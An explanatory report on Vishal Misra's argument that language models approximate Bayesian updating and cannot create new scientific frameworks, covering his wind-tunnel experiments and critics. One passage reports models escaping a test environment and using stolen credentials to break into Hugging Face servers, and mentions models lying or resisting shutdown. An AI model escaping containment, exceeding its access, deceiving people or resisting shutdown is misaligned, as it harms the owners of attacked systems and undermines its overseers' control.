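# Vishal Misra's argument that large language models cannot create new science

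## What Misra claims, and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that these models can refine and recombine what people already know but cannot create new science, in the sense of replacing the basic concepts in which a science states its theories. His standing example is a model whose training text stops before 1915. Give it unlimited computing power, wrote Misra (2025), in *Language models*, and "It will never derive Einstein's relativity." The model could improve Newtonian approximations and connect existing results in creative ways. Giving up absolute time for spacetime is a different matter for Misra, because it means "creating a new conceptual structure, not navigating within an existing one". (The date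 fits general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had dropped absolute time in 1905, so a strict version of the test needs an earlier cut-off.)

Misra concludes that larger versions of today's models will not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. His argument depends on a theory, which he came to through cricket, of what a language model does when it answers a prompt.

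### A cricket database and an invented language

Misra is a professor of computer science and vice dean for computing and AI at Columbia's engineering school. His field was computer networking, and he calls himself an outsider to machine learning. In the mid-1990s he helped found Cricinfo, a cricket website that ESPN later bought. The site has a searchable statistics database, StatsGuru, which hardly anyone used because its search form had about 20 drop-down menus, 15 checkboxes and 18 text fields. Misra told the story in The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026) to Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that donated the computers on which Misra and his colleagues later ran experiments. In January 2020 Misra again asked Cricinfo's editor why he didn't do something about StatsGuru. The editor jokingly asked why Misra didn't do something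 about it himself.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 later that year, and Misra tried using it to translate English questions into database queries. He invented a small query language for cricket statistics and put together about 1,500 English questions, each with its translation into that language. When a fan typed a new question, Misra's program looked up the most similar stored questions and placed them, with their translations, in front of the new one. The program could include only a few because GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. GPT-3 then continued the text with a correct query in Misra's language. Misra had the system working by October 2020, and ESPN put it into service in September 2021.

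Misra could not see why it worked. The query language was not in GPT-3's training data, because he had only just made it up. He also had not changed the model, because he had no access to its weights, the numbers inside a network that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Nothing carried over from one question to the next, so Misra's program had to supply the examples every time.

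### Prediction as updating

At each step, a language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in the GPT models Misra discusses. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights until the probabilities fit real text well. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems.

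Misra pictures a language model as a table with one row for every possible prompt and one column for every token that might come next. The table would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the length an early version of ChatGPT could handle, the number of rows has about 37,600 digits. But almost all of those rows are for gibberish prompts, and in the remaining rows almost all the next-token probabilities are close to zero. Misra says the network holds a compressed approximation of the table, and that when a prompt matches nothing in the training text, the model estimates its row from similar ones.

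Misra illustrates what happens along a row with the word "protein". Two likely next words are "shake" and "synthesis", and the one that appears changes what is likely to follow. "Protein shake" leads to gyms and exercise, while "protein synthesis" leads to cell biology. Misra regards this as Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose that a text containing "protein" is equally likely to be about fitness or about biology. These starting probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, are the prior. Suppose also that "shake" follows "protein" 38% of the time in fitness texts and 2% of the time in biology texts. Before the next word appears, the overall chance of "shake" is the average of the two, 20%. Once "shake" does appear, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a fitness text:

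P(fitness | "shake") = (0.38 × 0.5) / 0.20 = 0.95

This revised figure is the posterior. Predictions of later words now depend mostly on the fitness hypothesis. If "recipe" comes next in 10% of fitness texts and never in biology texts, its new probability is 0.95 × 10%, or 9.5%. Averaging the predictions of every hypothesis, with each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the posterior predictive distribution. In Misra's theory, a language model's output approximates this distribution.

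Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is, in bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities. Two equally likely topics have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 95% to 5% split has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. Misra applies this measure to the model's next token. A specific, detailed prompt has low entropy because it leaves few plausible continuations. *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), a written summary of an earlier podcast conversation with Casado, reports that Misra uses this idea to explain why models do better when they work through a problem step by step. They do better because each step follows a familiar procedure, so the next token is rarely very uncertain. Low entropy does not guarantee truth, and in the same conversation Misra described models as confident and wrong when they stray from the patterns they have learned.

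The cricket system is consistent with this account. Misra tracked GPT-3's probabilities as he added examples to the prompt. At first the model gave high probability to English words and almost none to the tokens of the query language. Those tokens became more likely with each example, and by the time the model reached the new question, it gave the right ones a probability of nearly 100%.

That resembles Bayesian updating, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of it. GPT-3 contains no labelled list of hypotheses and their priors, and critics told Misra that one can describe almost anything as Bayesian after the fact. In response, he designed what he calls Bayesian wind tunnels, small artificial tasks for which the correct posterior can be calculated exactly.

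### Three claims in one argument

Misra's conclusion about AGI rests on three claims that he and Casado often make in the same breath.

One claim, about mechanism, is that as a language model reads a prompt, it updates its predictions in a Bayesian way, within a space of patterns fixed by its training data. This report calls this the updating claim. Misra calls the space a Bayesian manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that can sit inside a larger one, as the surface of a globe sits in three dimensions. Misra accepted Casado's explanation that people reduce a very complicated universe to a simpler set of ideas and write those down, and the model learns the shape of what they wrote and moves around on it.

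Misra also claims that a model cannot leave this surface and make another. "[T]hese models navigate, they do not create," he said in the conversation that *Columbia CS Professor* summarises. This is the no-new-framework claim, and its example is relativity.

The architecture claim is that more parameters, data and computation will not remove the limit, so AGI needs a different design. Misra has become firmer about this. In October 2025 he put it as an opinion ("I think we need an architectural advance"). By March 2026 he was calling the idea that scale will solve everything a misconception, and arguing that research effort should go into something other than "larger models with more tokens".

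Evidence for one of the three claims may not support the others. If a model updated flawlessly over a space rich enough to contain relativity already, the updating claim would be true and the no-new-framework claim false. Or the limit might be real for a bare language model, but engineers might overcome it by connecting an ordinary model to a memory, a simulator or a program that checks proofs. Whether that would refute the architecture claim depends on what counts as architecture, which Misra has not defined precisely. The wind-tunnel experiments were built to test the updating claim, and the other two need further argument.

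### What Misra means by AGI

The conclusion also depends on how AGI is defined. WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) collected some rival definitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed testing whether a program could work in jobs such as accounting or construction. Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak's test was whether a machine could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee.

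Misra would instead test for AGI by training a model on physics from before relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. If it does, he told Casado, "then we have AGI". He calls this the Einstein test, concedes that the bar is high, and predicts that current models will fail. He recalled that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed the same test at a summit in India a few weeks before. On the easier criteria, Misra said that language models have already passed the Turing test and do economically useful work every day. Casado objected that they don't do this work without human help, and Misra replied that this might change within six months for well-defined coding tasks.

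So Misra and people who expect AGI soon disagree partly about what "AGI" means. Someone who defines it by the jobs a system can do could fully accept his claim that language models cannot create new frameworks and still expect scaling to produce AGI, because few jobs involve replacing the concepts of physics.

In the same conversation, Misra also described AGI as what will exist once researchers have solved two problems. One is learning after training. Human brains keep changing throughout life, but a language model's weights are frozen, so whatever it works out in one conversation is gone by the next. Letting the weights change is risky because a network that learns something new can lose what it knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

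The other problem Misra sees is that deep learning, the family of methods to which language models belong, finds correlations and does not build models of cause and effect. He borrows a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom level is association, such as noticing that a falling barometer goes with rain. The second is intervention, such as knowing that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain. The top level, the counterfactual, covers questions such as whether yesterday's storm would have come had the air pressure stayed high. Misra places current models on the bottom level and people on all three. He says that when someone throws a pen at you, you quickly simulate where it is going and duck, rather than calculating the probability of pain.

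A system could satisfy one of these accounts of AGI without satisfying the other. The Einstein test depends only on what a system produces, while the list of missing parts concerns how it works. If a model with frozen weights did produce relativity, it would pass the test and still lack one of the two things that Misra considers necessary. He presumably thinks this can't happen, but that is the point in dispute. Asked whether AGI needs an entirely new architecture, he said that language models are "definitely part of the solution" and that something has to be added to them.

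### How the position developed

Misra's public doubts began in April 2023, when he showed a reporter how to break GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He said it "sometimes fails at simple things". In the example WIRED printed, he asked for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Only four of the answers had it there, and one of those, "Bekind", is not a word. When asked to pick out the mistakes, the chatbot flagged three answers that had the "k" in the right place and missed "Market" and "Wicket", which did not.

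Blunders like that are a poor basis for a claim about permanent limits, because the next model may not make them. Misra's October 2025 argument is different because he accepts that models do well on what is already known and places the barrier at the hardest thing scientists do. He also forecast that progress after GPT-4 was flattening into small improvements, like those in each year's phone camera, which now looks wrong. By September 2026, Ortutay (2026) was looking back in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* on a summer of revelations about AI's rapid development. Misra's claim that models cannot create new frameworks does not depend on the forecast, since models could improve very quickly at everything else.

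In 2026 Misra also became a regular critic of warnings about AI catastrophe. In September he responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Amodei called on the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Columbia University's *Talks & Media* list includes Misra's comments over the following days. He spoke to StratNews Global about overstated timelines for superintelligence and about putting auditors and security experts inside AI companies. He told CNET how talk of extinction can end up putting the companies in charge of their own regulation, and told The Independent that misuse and poor security are more immediate risks. The same month he published an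 essay, *Show Me the Loop: The AI Doom Scenarios, Catalogued*.

His remarks to Ortutay were about an incident in July, when OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Misra said, and he blamed lax security. In March, he had similarly attributed reported cases of models lying or resisting being shut down to the stories in their training text.

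Misra's argument about new science supports this view of risk less than one might expect. Breaking into a server with stolen credentials requires no new conceptual framework, and a system limited to known ideas still has many known attacks available. Misra's own emphasis on misuse and weak security is consistent with this.

Misra's argument is more closely connected to timelines. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, cites a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the chance of AI matching or beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027 at 35–65%. Top experts sometimes create new frameworks, so if Misra is right about the limit, nothing built by scaling current models will meet that description, in 2027 or later. Tadepalli also thinks the forecast is too high, but on narrower grounds, because evidence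 that AI is speeding up AI research does not show that the gains will carry over to other fields, where data may be slow to collect. More data could eventually resolve that objection but not Misra's, which concerns what this kind of model can ever do and so needs much stronger support.

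## The evidence that language models update like Bayesian reasoners

Misra first explained the cricket system with the imaginary table of prompts and next-token probabilities. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) turned the table into a statistical theory of how a model fills in a row it has never seen. A network converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places similar prompts close together. Misra and Dalal, a statistician at Columbia, assume that if one embedding lies halfway between two others, its next-token probabilities lie halfway between theirs. Under this assumption, small changes in the embedding cause small changes in the prediction, and a model can estimate an unfamiliar row by blending familiar ones. The blend acts as the prior and the prompt as the new evidence.

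Suppose there are only two possible labels, A and B, and training has left the model with expectations equivalent to having seen A α times and B β times. After a prompt with n examples, x of them labelled A, the probability of A is (α + x)/(α + β + n). If α is 1 and β is 9, the probability of A starts at 10%. Ten examples labelled A raise it to 11/20, or 55%. Dalal and Misra displayed the next-token probabilities of Llama, an openly available model, and saw them adapt to the examples in the prompt, as GPT-3's had.

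Critics had good reason to be unimpressed. If a program assigns probabilities token by token, multiplying them gives a probability for every complete text, and each next-token prediction is what Bayes' rule gives for that overall distribution. So every such program, even a very bad one, is Bayesian relative to some prior. The claim has content only if someone fixes the prior and works out the right answer before looking at the model. Misra told The a16z Show that some of the hostility came from the old quarrel between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians, but he also said of the critics that "maybe they have a point". He replied to them with three papers, published with Dalal and Naman Agarwal in December 2025.

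### What training aims at

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) begins with a known result about cross-entropy, the quantity that a language model is trained to minimise. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast in the long run is a 70% chance of heads.

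Their Theorem 1 applies this to a family of tasks. A hidden parameter θ, drawn from a prior π(θ), determines which task the model faces. The model sees a context c of worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and must predict the answer y to a new question x. The predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy is

q*(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ, where p(θ | c) ∝ π(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The second expression is Bayes' rule, in which the posterior probability of a task is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the examples under that task. The integral makes q* the posterior predictive distribution, with the possible tasks as the hypotheses. The proof is that, for any context and question, the best forecast is the true conditional probability of y, which expands into the integral by the rules of probability.

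The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so experiments are needed to test whether a real network comes close to this ideal. The prior in the formula is the distribution of tasks in training, and Misra's argument about new science builds on this point.

### Tasks with a known answer

In the simplest wind tunnel, the network has to work out a code that matches each of 20 symbols to a different one of 20 values. It receives the pairs one at a time and must predict the value for each new symbol. Earlier pairs rule out the values already used but don't indicate which of the remaining values is right, so the correct forecast gives every unused value an equal probability. After 16 pairs, 4 values remain, each with a probability of 1/4, and the entropy is log₂(4) = 2 bits. After one more pair, the entropy falls to log₂(3), about 1.58 bits.

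There are 20! possible codes, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so a network cannot memorise them. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's major language models, with only 2.67 million parameters. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of its forecasts was off by 0.003 bits on average. Entropy measures how confident a forecast is, not whether it favours the right value, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For new symbols, the network misplaced about 2.7% of its probability.

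A harder task uses hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states, here five, and emit a visible symbol at each step. To track the hidden state, an observer works out where the process has probably moved and then adjusts for how well each state explains the new symbol. Each sequence began with a header encoding the probabilities of its process. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on 20-step sequences, had an error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. The error grew smoothly, with no sudden rise after step 20, which suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could keep repeating. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier positions in the text, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

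Agarwal and colleagues also compared transformers with the LSTM and the newer Mamba, two designs that read a sequence in order and carry forward a running summary. Mamba has more flexible control over what the summary keeps. They added a recall task, in which the network sees pairs of items and must later supply the partner of one of them.

| Network | Secret code (error, bits) | Hidden Markov model (error, bits) | Recall (correct) |
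|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| No attention or running summary | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM can solve the code because the task only requires tracking which values have been used. It fails when it has to update its beliefs as a process changes, or when it has to look something up. These failures are the best answer to the objection that anything can be called Bayesian, because all four designs had the same training objective and some still missed the Bayesian answer by a wide margin.

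The table also shows how much a transformer's error depends on tuning. The transformer in the table is nearly the same size as the one described above, but its error on hidden Markov models is about 650 times as large, because the authors had optimised the other one for the task. Misra said on The a16z Show that the transformer "was matching the distribution perfectly", which fits the best result better than the typical one.

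The authors limit the claim to tracking a hidden state and eliminating hypotheses, and say that they have not shown "general Bayesian model selection". The tasks supply the hypothesis space in advance. Every code in training was one-to-one, so the network never had to come up with the idea of a one-to-one code, and the header gave it the rules of each hidden Markov process. They have shown that a small network can weigh hypotheses almost perfectly when its training supplies them.

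### What happens inside the network

At each position in a text, attention compares a "query" with the "keys" of earlier positions and retrieves "values" from those that match. All three are lists of numbers. In the trained wind-tunnel networks, 84–90% of the variation in the values lay along a single direction. A value's place along it tracked the entropy of the correct posterior, with uncertain states towards one end and confident states towards the other. The authors call the curve these values form a value manifold.

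The value manifold is a measured curve that shows how unsure the network is. It differs from the Bayesian manifold in Misra's public argument, which is a space of ideas, and it is not evidence about which ideas a model can reach.

How does training produce such a structure? Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived the forces on a single attention unit:

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ)

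Here L is the cross-entropy loss, sᵢⱼ is the score for how well position i's query matches position j's key, and αᵢⱼ is the resulting share of attention. The term bᵢⱼ measures how much the value at j raises the loss at i, and b̄ᵢ is its attention-weighted average. Training moves each score against this gradient, so attention shifts away from values that raise the loss more than average and towards those that lower it. Each value also changes to reduce the loss at the positions that attend to it most. The two changes reinforce each other. In the wind tunnels, attention settled early, while the values continued to sharpen.

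The authors compare this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the clusters' centres. They offer the comparison as an interpretation and do not prove that the process must improve at each step. In a toy prediction task, they let the values learn ten times faster than the rest of the network, and the network reached the ordinary method's final loss in 430 steps instead of 1,000. But the ordinary run used the slower rate throughout, so part of the gain may come from faster learning. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls the wind-tunnel evidence striking but points out that the gradient formulas describe training. The formulas bear on what a finished network does only through Theorem 1 and the evidence that training builds the geometry.

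*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looks for the same geometry in openly available language models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Restricting the prompts to mathematics was supposed to flatten the values towards a single line. The share of variation along the two main directions rose from 51% to 74% in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 61% to 64% in Phi-2. The paper gives incompatible figures for Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, with the main direction accounting for 80% of the variation in one place and 12–25% in another.

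Agarwal and colleagues also tested updating directly, using prompts that contained up to eight words labelled positive or negative, some of them wrongly, followed by a word to classify. They calculated the correct posterior from an assumed prior and compared its entropy with the model's. The average error was 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the five models, and 0.31 to 0.44 bits for Phi-2, Llama and Pythia. In these four models, the internal values moved along the uncertainty direction as examples accumulated, and shuffling the labels largely stopped the movement. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses a compressed form of attention, had an error of 0.59 bits, and its internal values showed no such movement.

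These errors are far larger than those in the wind tunnels. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the ambiguity of natural language and to the models not having been trained on the task. When they deleted the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M, its accuracy at updating changed by less than 1%. They concluded that the manifold is a "representational trace" of the computation and does not perform it. They also state that they do not claim large models compute true posteriors for natural language. Misra rarely mentions this reservation in interviews.

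### Choosing between kinds of rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026) addressed part of what the earlier work had left out. Its networks had to infer both the kind of rule behind the data and the particular rule. Suppose the numbers 0 to 15 are arranged in a circle, and the rule is equally likely to be a shift, which moves every number the same distance round the circle, or an arbitrary one-to-one code. The first three input-output pairs all fit a shift of 5. If the rule is a shift, the first pair determines it, and the other two are certain to fit. If the rule is an arbitrary code, the chance that the other two fit is 1/15 × 1/14, or 1/210. The posterior probability of a shift is therefore 210/211, about 99.5%, so Bayes' rule favours the simpler kind of rule even though both kinds started out equally likely.

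A network with 2.8 million parameters learned this to within 0.12 bits. It came closer, to within about 0.01 bits, on rules that swap symbols in pairs, so if A goes to B, B goes to A. This is model selection, which goes beyond the 2025 results, though both kinds of rule were again in the training data.

When the experimenters gave the numbers new names in every sequence and supplied a key at the start, the error on shifts rose to 1.28 bits. A network 112 times larger still had an error of 1.17 bits. A separately trained network could read the key with 100% accuracy, and others could do the arithmetic when the names stayed fixed, but a network that had to do both got only 18.6% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The renaming did not affect results on paired swaps, because spotting them takes no arithmetic. The networks also never learned to recognise rules of the form ax + b, even with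 integers as tokens and about nine times as many parameters.

These networks had to answer at once, with no room to write out intermediate steps, and Dalal and colleagues leave open whether better training would succeed with ax + b, so this result is poor evidence that scaling does not help. They also tried the paired-swap task on five commercial models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now superseded. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence came in, but their errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits. Dalal and colleagues treat the comparison with their own network as only a rough indication, because they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from partial lists or 20 samples.

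### Large language models

Studies by other groups have had mixed results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave models sequences of biased coin flips and found that they broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most of the deviation came from poor priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families before any instruction training and found that larger and more capable ones updated more coherently, as one would expect if training drives models towards the ideal in Theorem 1.

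Evidence against this view comes from a 2024 paper, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, which tested whether models satisfy a consistency condition called the martingale property. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make tomorrow. Someone who expects to be more confident of heads after the next flip, whichever way it lands, should be more confident already. Models violated the condition in experiments that *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes as using simple synthetic data, such as yes-or-no outcomes.

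*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a May 2026 Apple study by Chen, Jörke and colleagues, challenges the Bayesian view more directly. Chen and colleagues treat a language model as a rule that takes in beliefs and evidence and returns new beliefs. They measure how far the result departs from a Bayesian update, and call this departure the information processing gap. They tried several ways of having models incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed a heuristic the model had learned, and the heuristics often did better on the task.

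This can happen because a Bayesian update is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. Suppose a model estimates that a symptom is 20 times as common in people with a disease as in others, when the true figure is 3. An exact update will make it far too confident that someone with the symptom has the disease, and a cruder, smaller update may be more accurate. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong. The result is mixed for Misra, because large models can update in a Bayesian way but don't always do so, and good performance doesn't show that they have.

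The newest evidence is less favourable to Misra. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) tested models on a game of twenty questions and on an artificial problem whose posterior can be calculated exactly. When they did not write out their reasoning, models of every family and release year failed to update accurately.

Some of this conflict arises because the experiments define the correct answer differently. Under Theorem 1, the ideal network is Bayesian relative to its own training data. In a wind tunnel, the experimenter generates that data and so knows the prior. A model trained on the web has a prior that nobody can write down, and its predictions may reasonably differ from those of an experimenter who assumes that all coin biases are equally likely. The model may also treat the order of the flips as relevant, which would excuse some violations of the martingale property. But if any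 mismatch can be blamed on an unknown prior, the claim that large models update like Bayesian reasoners is again impossible to test, as critics originally said.

The theorem also covers only training that minimises cross-entropy. It does not imply that a model will still output posterior probabilities after developers train it further by rewarding good answers.

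## From Bayesian updating to the claim that no new framework is possible

A perfect Bayesian reasoner can still discover things, so Misra needs more than the updating claim to reach his conclusion. He has not set the argument out formally, but his essays and interviews suggest four premises:

1. A trained language model approximates the posterior predictive distribution of its training text.
2. That distribution gives negligible probability to ideas that the text lacks or heavily outweighs.
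3. A new conceptual framework is an idea of that kind.
4. Scaling makes the approximation more accurate without enlarging the space of ideas.

The wind-tunnel experiments support the first premise for small networks, and the evidence for large ones is mixed. The premise also has a gap that better experiments would not close, because Theorem 1 concerns the average loss over the training distribution. A prompt that never occurs in that distribution adds nothing to the loss, so the theorem does not constrain how the model answers it. New science presumably starts from such prompts. Misra could appeal to his 2024 account, in which a model fills in an unfamiliar row by blending similar ones. That is a reasonable guess about how networks generalise, but it is an extra assumption.

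### Small priors and zero priors

On The a16z Show, Casado suggested that training data exert a kind of gravity, so that if everybody has said X and there is a little evidence for Y, the model will always output X. Misra agreed and added that the model would treat Y as an anomaly.

Bayes' rule guarantees this only if Y has a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Enough evidence can make a theory with a small prior probable. Suppose the odds on a new theory start at one to a million, and physicists find 20 independent anomalies, each twice as probable under the new theory as under the old one. The odds become 2²⁰/1,000,000, or about 1.05 to 1. Ten more such anomalies would make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

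A language model never has a prior of exactly zero, because its last step gives every token some probability. But so does a program that picks tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that program's chance of writing a particular 5,000-token paper is about 1 in 10²³⁵⁰⁰, and no realistic amount of evidence could overcome a prior that small. Misra's premise therefore depends on how small the model's prior is, and nobody has measured this for an idea like relativity.

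Misra can also object that real anomalies are less tidy than my invented ones would suggest.

In *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, Misra (2026) recounts the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for changes in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the ether theory by proposing that objects shrink in the direction of motion by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. With that addition, the old theory predicts the null result as well as relativity does, so the result no longer favours either. A Bayesian can still penalise the proposal for being improbable in itself, but that again depends on the prior.

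A more serious problem is that the models learn to predict what people write rather than to judge what is true. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* how astronomers explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A model trained on their writings would predict the text accurately by proposing Vulcan too, even though the planet doesn't exist. This is Misra's best argument about models that only continue text, and it holds even if relativity has a reasonable prior probability. But the limit comes from the training objective, so a different objective might remove it.

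### What counts as a new framework

"Einstein had to create a new manifold," Misra told Casado. The value manifold from the wind-tunnel experiments does not support this claim. Nobody has measured a manifold of ideas, found its edge, or shown that relativity lies beyond it.

The history of relativity shows how hard it would be to draw that edge. In 1905 Einstein started from two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and so is the speed of light. From these he derived the Lorentz transformation, which relates the time t and position x of an event for one observer to its time t′ for another moving at speed v:

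t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. Physicists already had this formula. As Zahavy notes, Henri Poincaré had called t′ "fictitious time", while Einstein held that it was simply time. The postulates also had precedents, one in Galileo's mechanics and the other in Maxwell's theory of light. Einstein made the postulates basic and dropped absolute time because it conflicted with them.

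One could call that a recombination of known parts. If the Bayesian manifold contains every combination of known ideas, special relativity may lie inside it. If it contains only ideas close to what people have written, Misra needs a measure of closeness, which he has not given. Without one, he can always say afterwards that whatever a model found was inside the manifold. When language models helped the computer scientist Donald Knuth with a mathematical problem in 2026, Misra placed their solutions in the old manifold and Knuth's general proof in a new one.

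Misra could reply that the availability of the parts proves little, since every book recombines letters. The parts can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and Einstein picked one that contradicted a standard textbook assumption. This is a good reply, but it replaces the claim that a new framework is impossible with the claim that one is hard to find, and more computation or better guidance can make the search easier.

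With Misra's 1915 cut-off, the training text would contain special relativity and much of the work towards general relativity. It would include Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable (the equivalence principle), his 1912 proposal that gravity bends light, and the draft theory he published with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1913. Grossmann had come close to the final equations but set them aside because he wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Finding that error and finishing the theory would be impressive, but a much smaller step than inventing spacetime.

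Some of the clues Misra cites came after general relativity. On the podcast he listed black holes and gravitational lensing, the bending of light by massive objects, among the signs that something was wrong with Newtonian mechanics. Both are consequences of general relativity, and Misra said a moment later that black holes follow from Einstein's equation. Arthur Eddington's team measured the bending of starlight in 1919. According to Zahavy, the only known anomaly in Newtonian gravity was Mercury's orbit. Having only one anomaly makes Einstein's achievement harder to reproduce, but it also weakens the idea that a model would fail because the majority view outweighed many anomalies.

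Evidence for a new theory doesn't have to be an anomaly, though. Gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls an object, and inertial mass determines how hard the object is to accelerate. By Einstein's time, Loránd Eötvös had shown that the two are equal to about one part in a billion. General relativity requires them to be equal, while Newton's theory works with any ratio. If a Newtonian had considered every ratio between 0 and 2 equally likely, this agreement would favour relativity by about a billion to one, equivalent to 30 of the doublings above. But Newtonians had accepted the equality as a brute fact, which again shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the prior.

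### Rewards and checkers

The premise about scaling is roughly right for a fixed body of text. The ideal predictor in Theorem 1 depends only on the training distribution, and extra parameters and computation bring a network closer to it. A larger network may still pick up patterns that a smaller one missed, and more data changes the distribution.

Developers also train models in ways that Theorem 1 does not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a problem, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version, which penalises drift from the original model, the ideal result is

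p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the original model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn nothing. With β at 0.1, its probability rises to about 69%. A rare idea has become the usual answer, with no change to the text the model first learned from.

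Search can get a similar result without changing the model's weights. In 10,000 independent attempts, the same model has a 63% chance of producing the right answer at least once, and a reliable checker will pick it out if it appears. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of Zahavy's examples, combines the two approaches by learning from proofs that a computer has checked.

Misra replies that the formula multiplies the original probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. In practice, though, models learn in stages, and success on easier problems changes what they try on harder ones. Misra also argues that checkers need something to check against. A proof checker takes its axioms as given, whereas a new framework in physics replaces existing axioms. Zahavy adds that a system rewarded for accurate predictions would have found almost no error in Newton's theory to correct.

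Yet Einstein could check his work before anyone measured the bending of starlight. He required his equations to reduce to Newton's for weak gravity and to hold in all coordinate systems, and in November 1915 he showed that they gave the right orbit for Mercury. Such checks can go wrong, as Grossmann's did, and they are harder to automate than proof checking, but they still rule out many candidates.

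### Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

In a March 2026 essay, Misra reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which starts from pi. Someone reading pi's digits one by one could not predict the next better than chance, yet a program of a few lines can print any number of them. Misra argues that Shannon entropy captures how unpredictable the digits are, while Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, captures the process that generates them. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is based on Shannon's measure. "Deep learning learns the outputs," he wrote. "It does not learn the program." He regards Einstein's equation for gravity as a very short program that accounts for everything from Mercury's orbit to the corrections in GPS.

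But pi does not illustrate the difference between the two measures. Entropy is a property of a source, meaning a probability distribution over possible strings, not of a single string. A source that always produces the digits of pi has only one possible output, so its entropy is zero. Misra told Casado that the entropy of pi's digits is infinite, but that would be true of an endless series of random digits, each of which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

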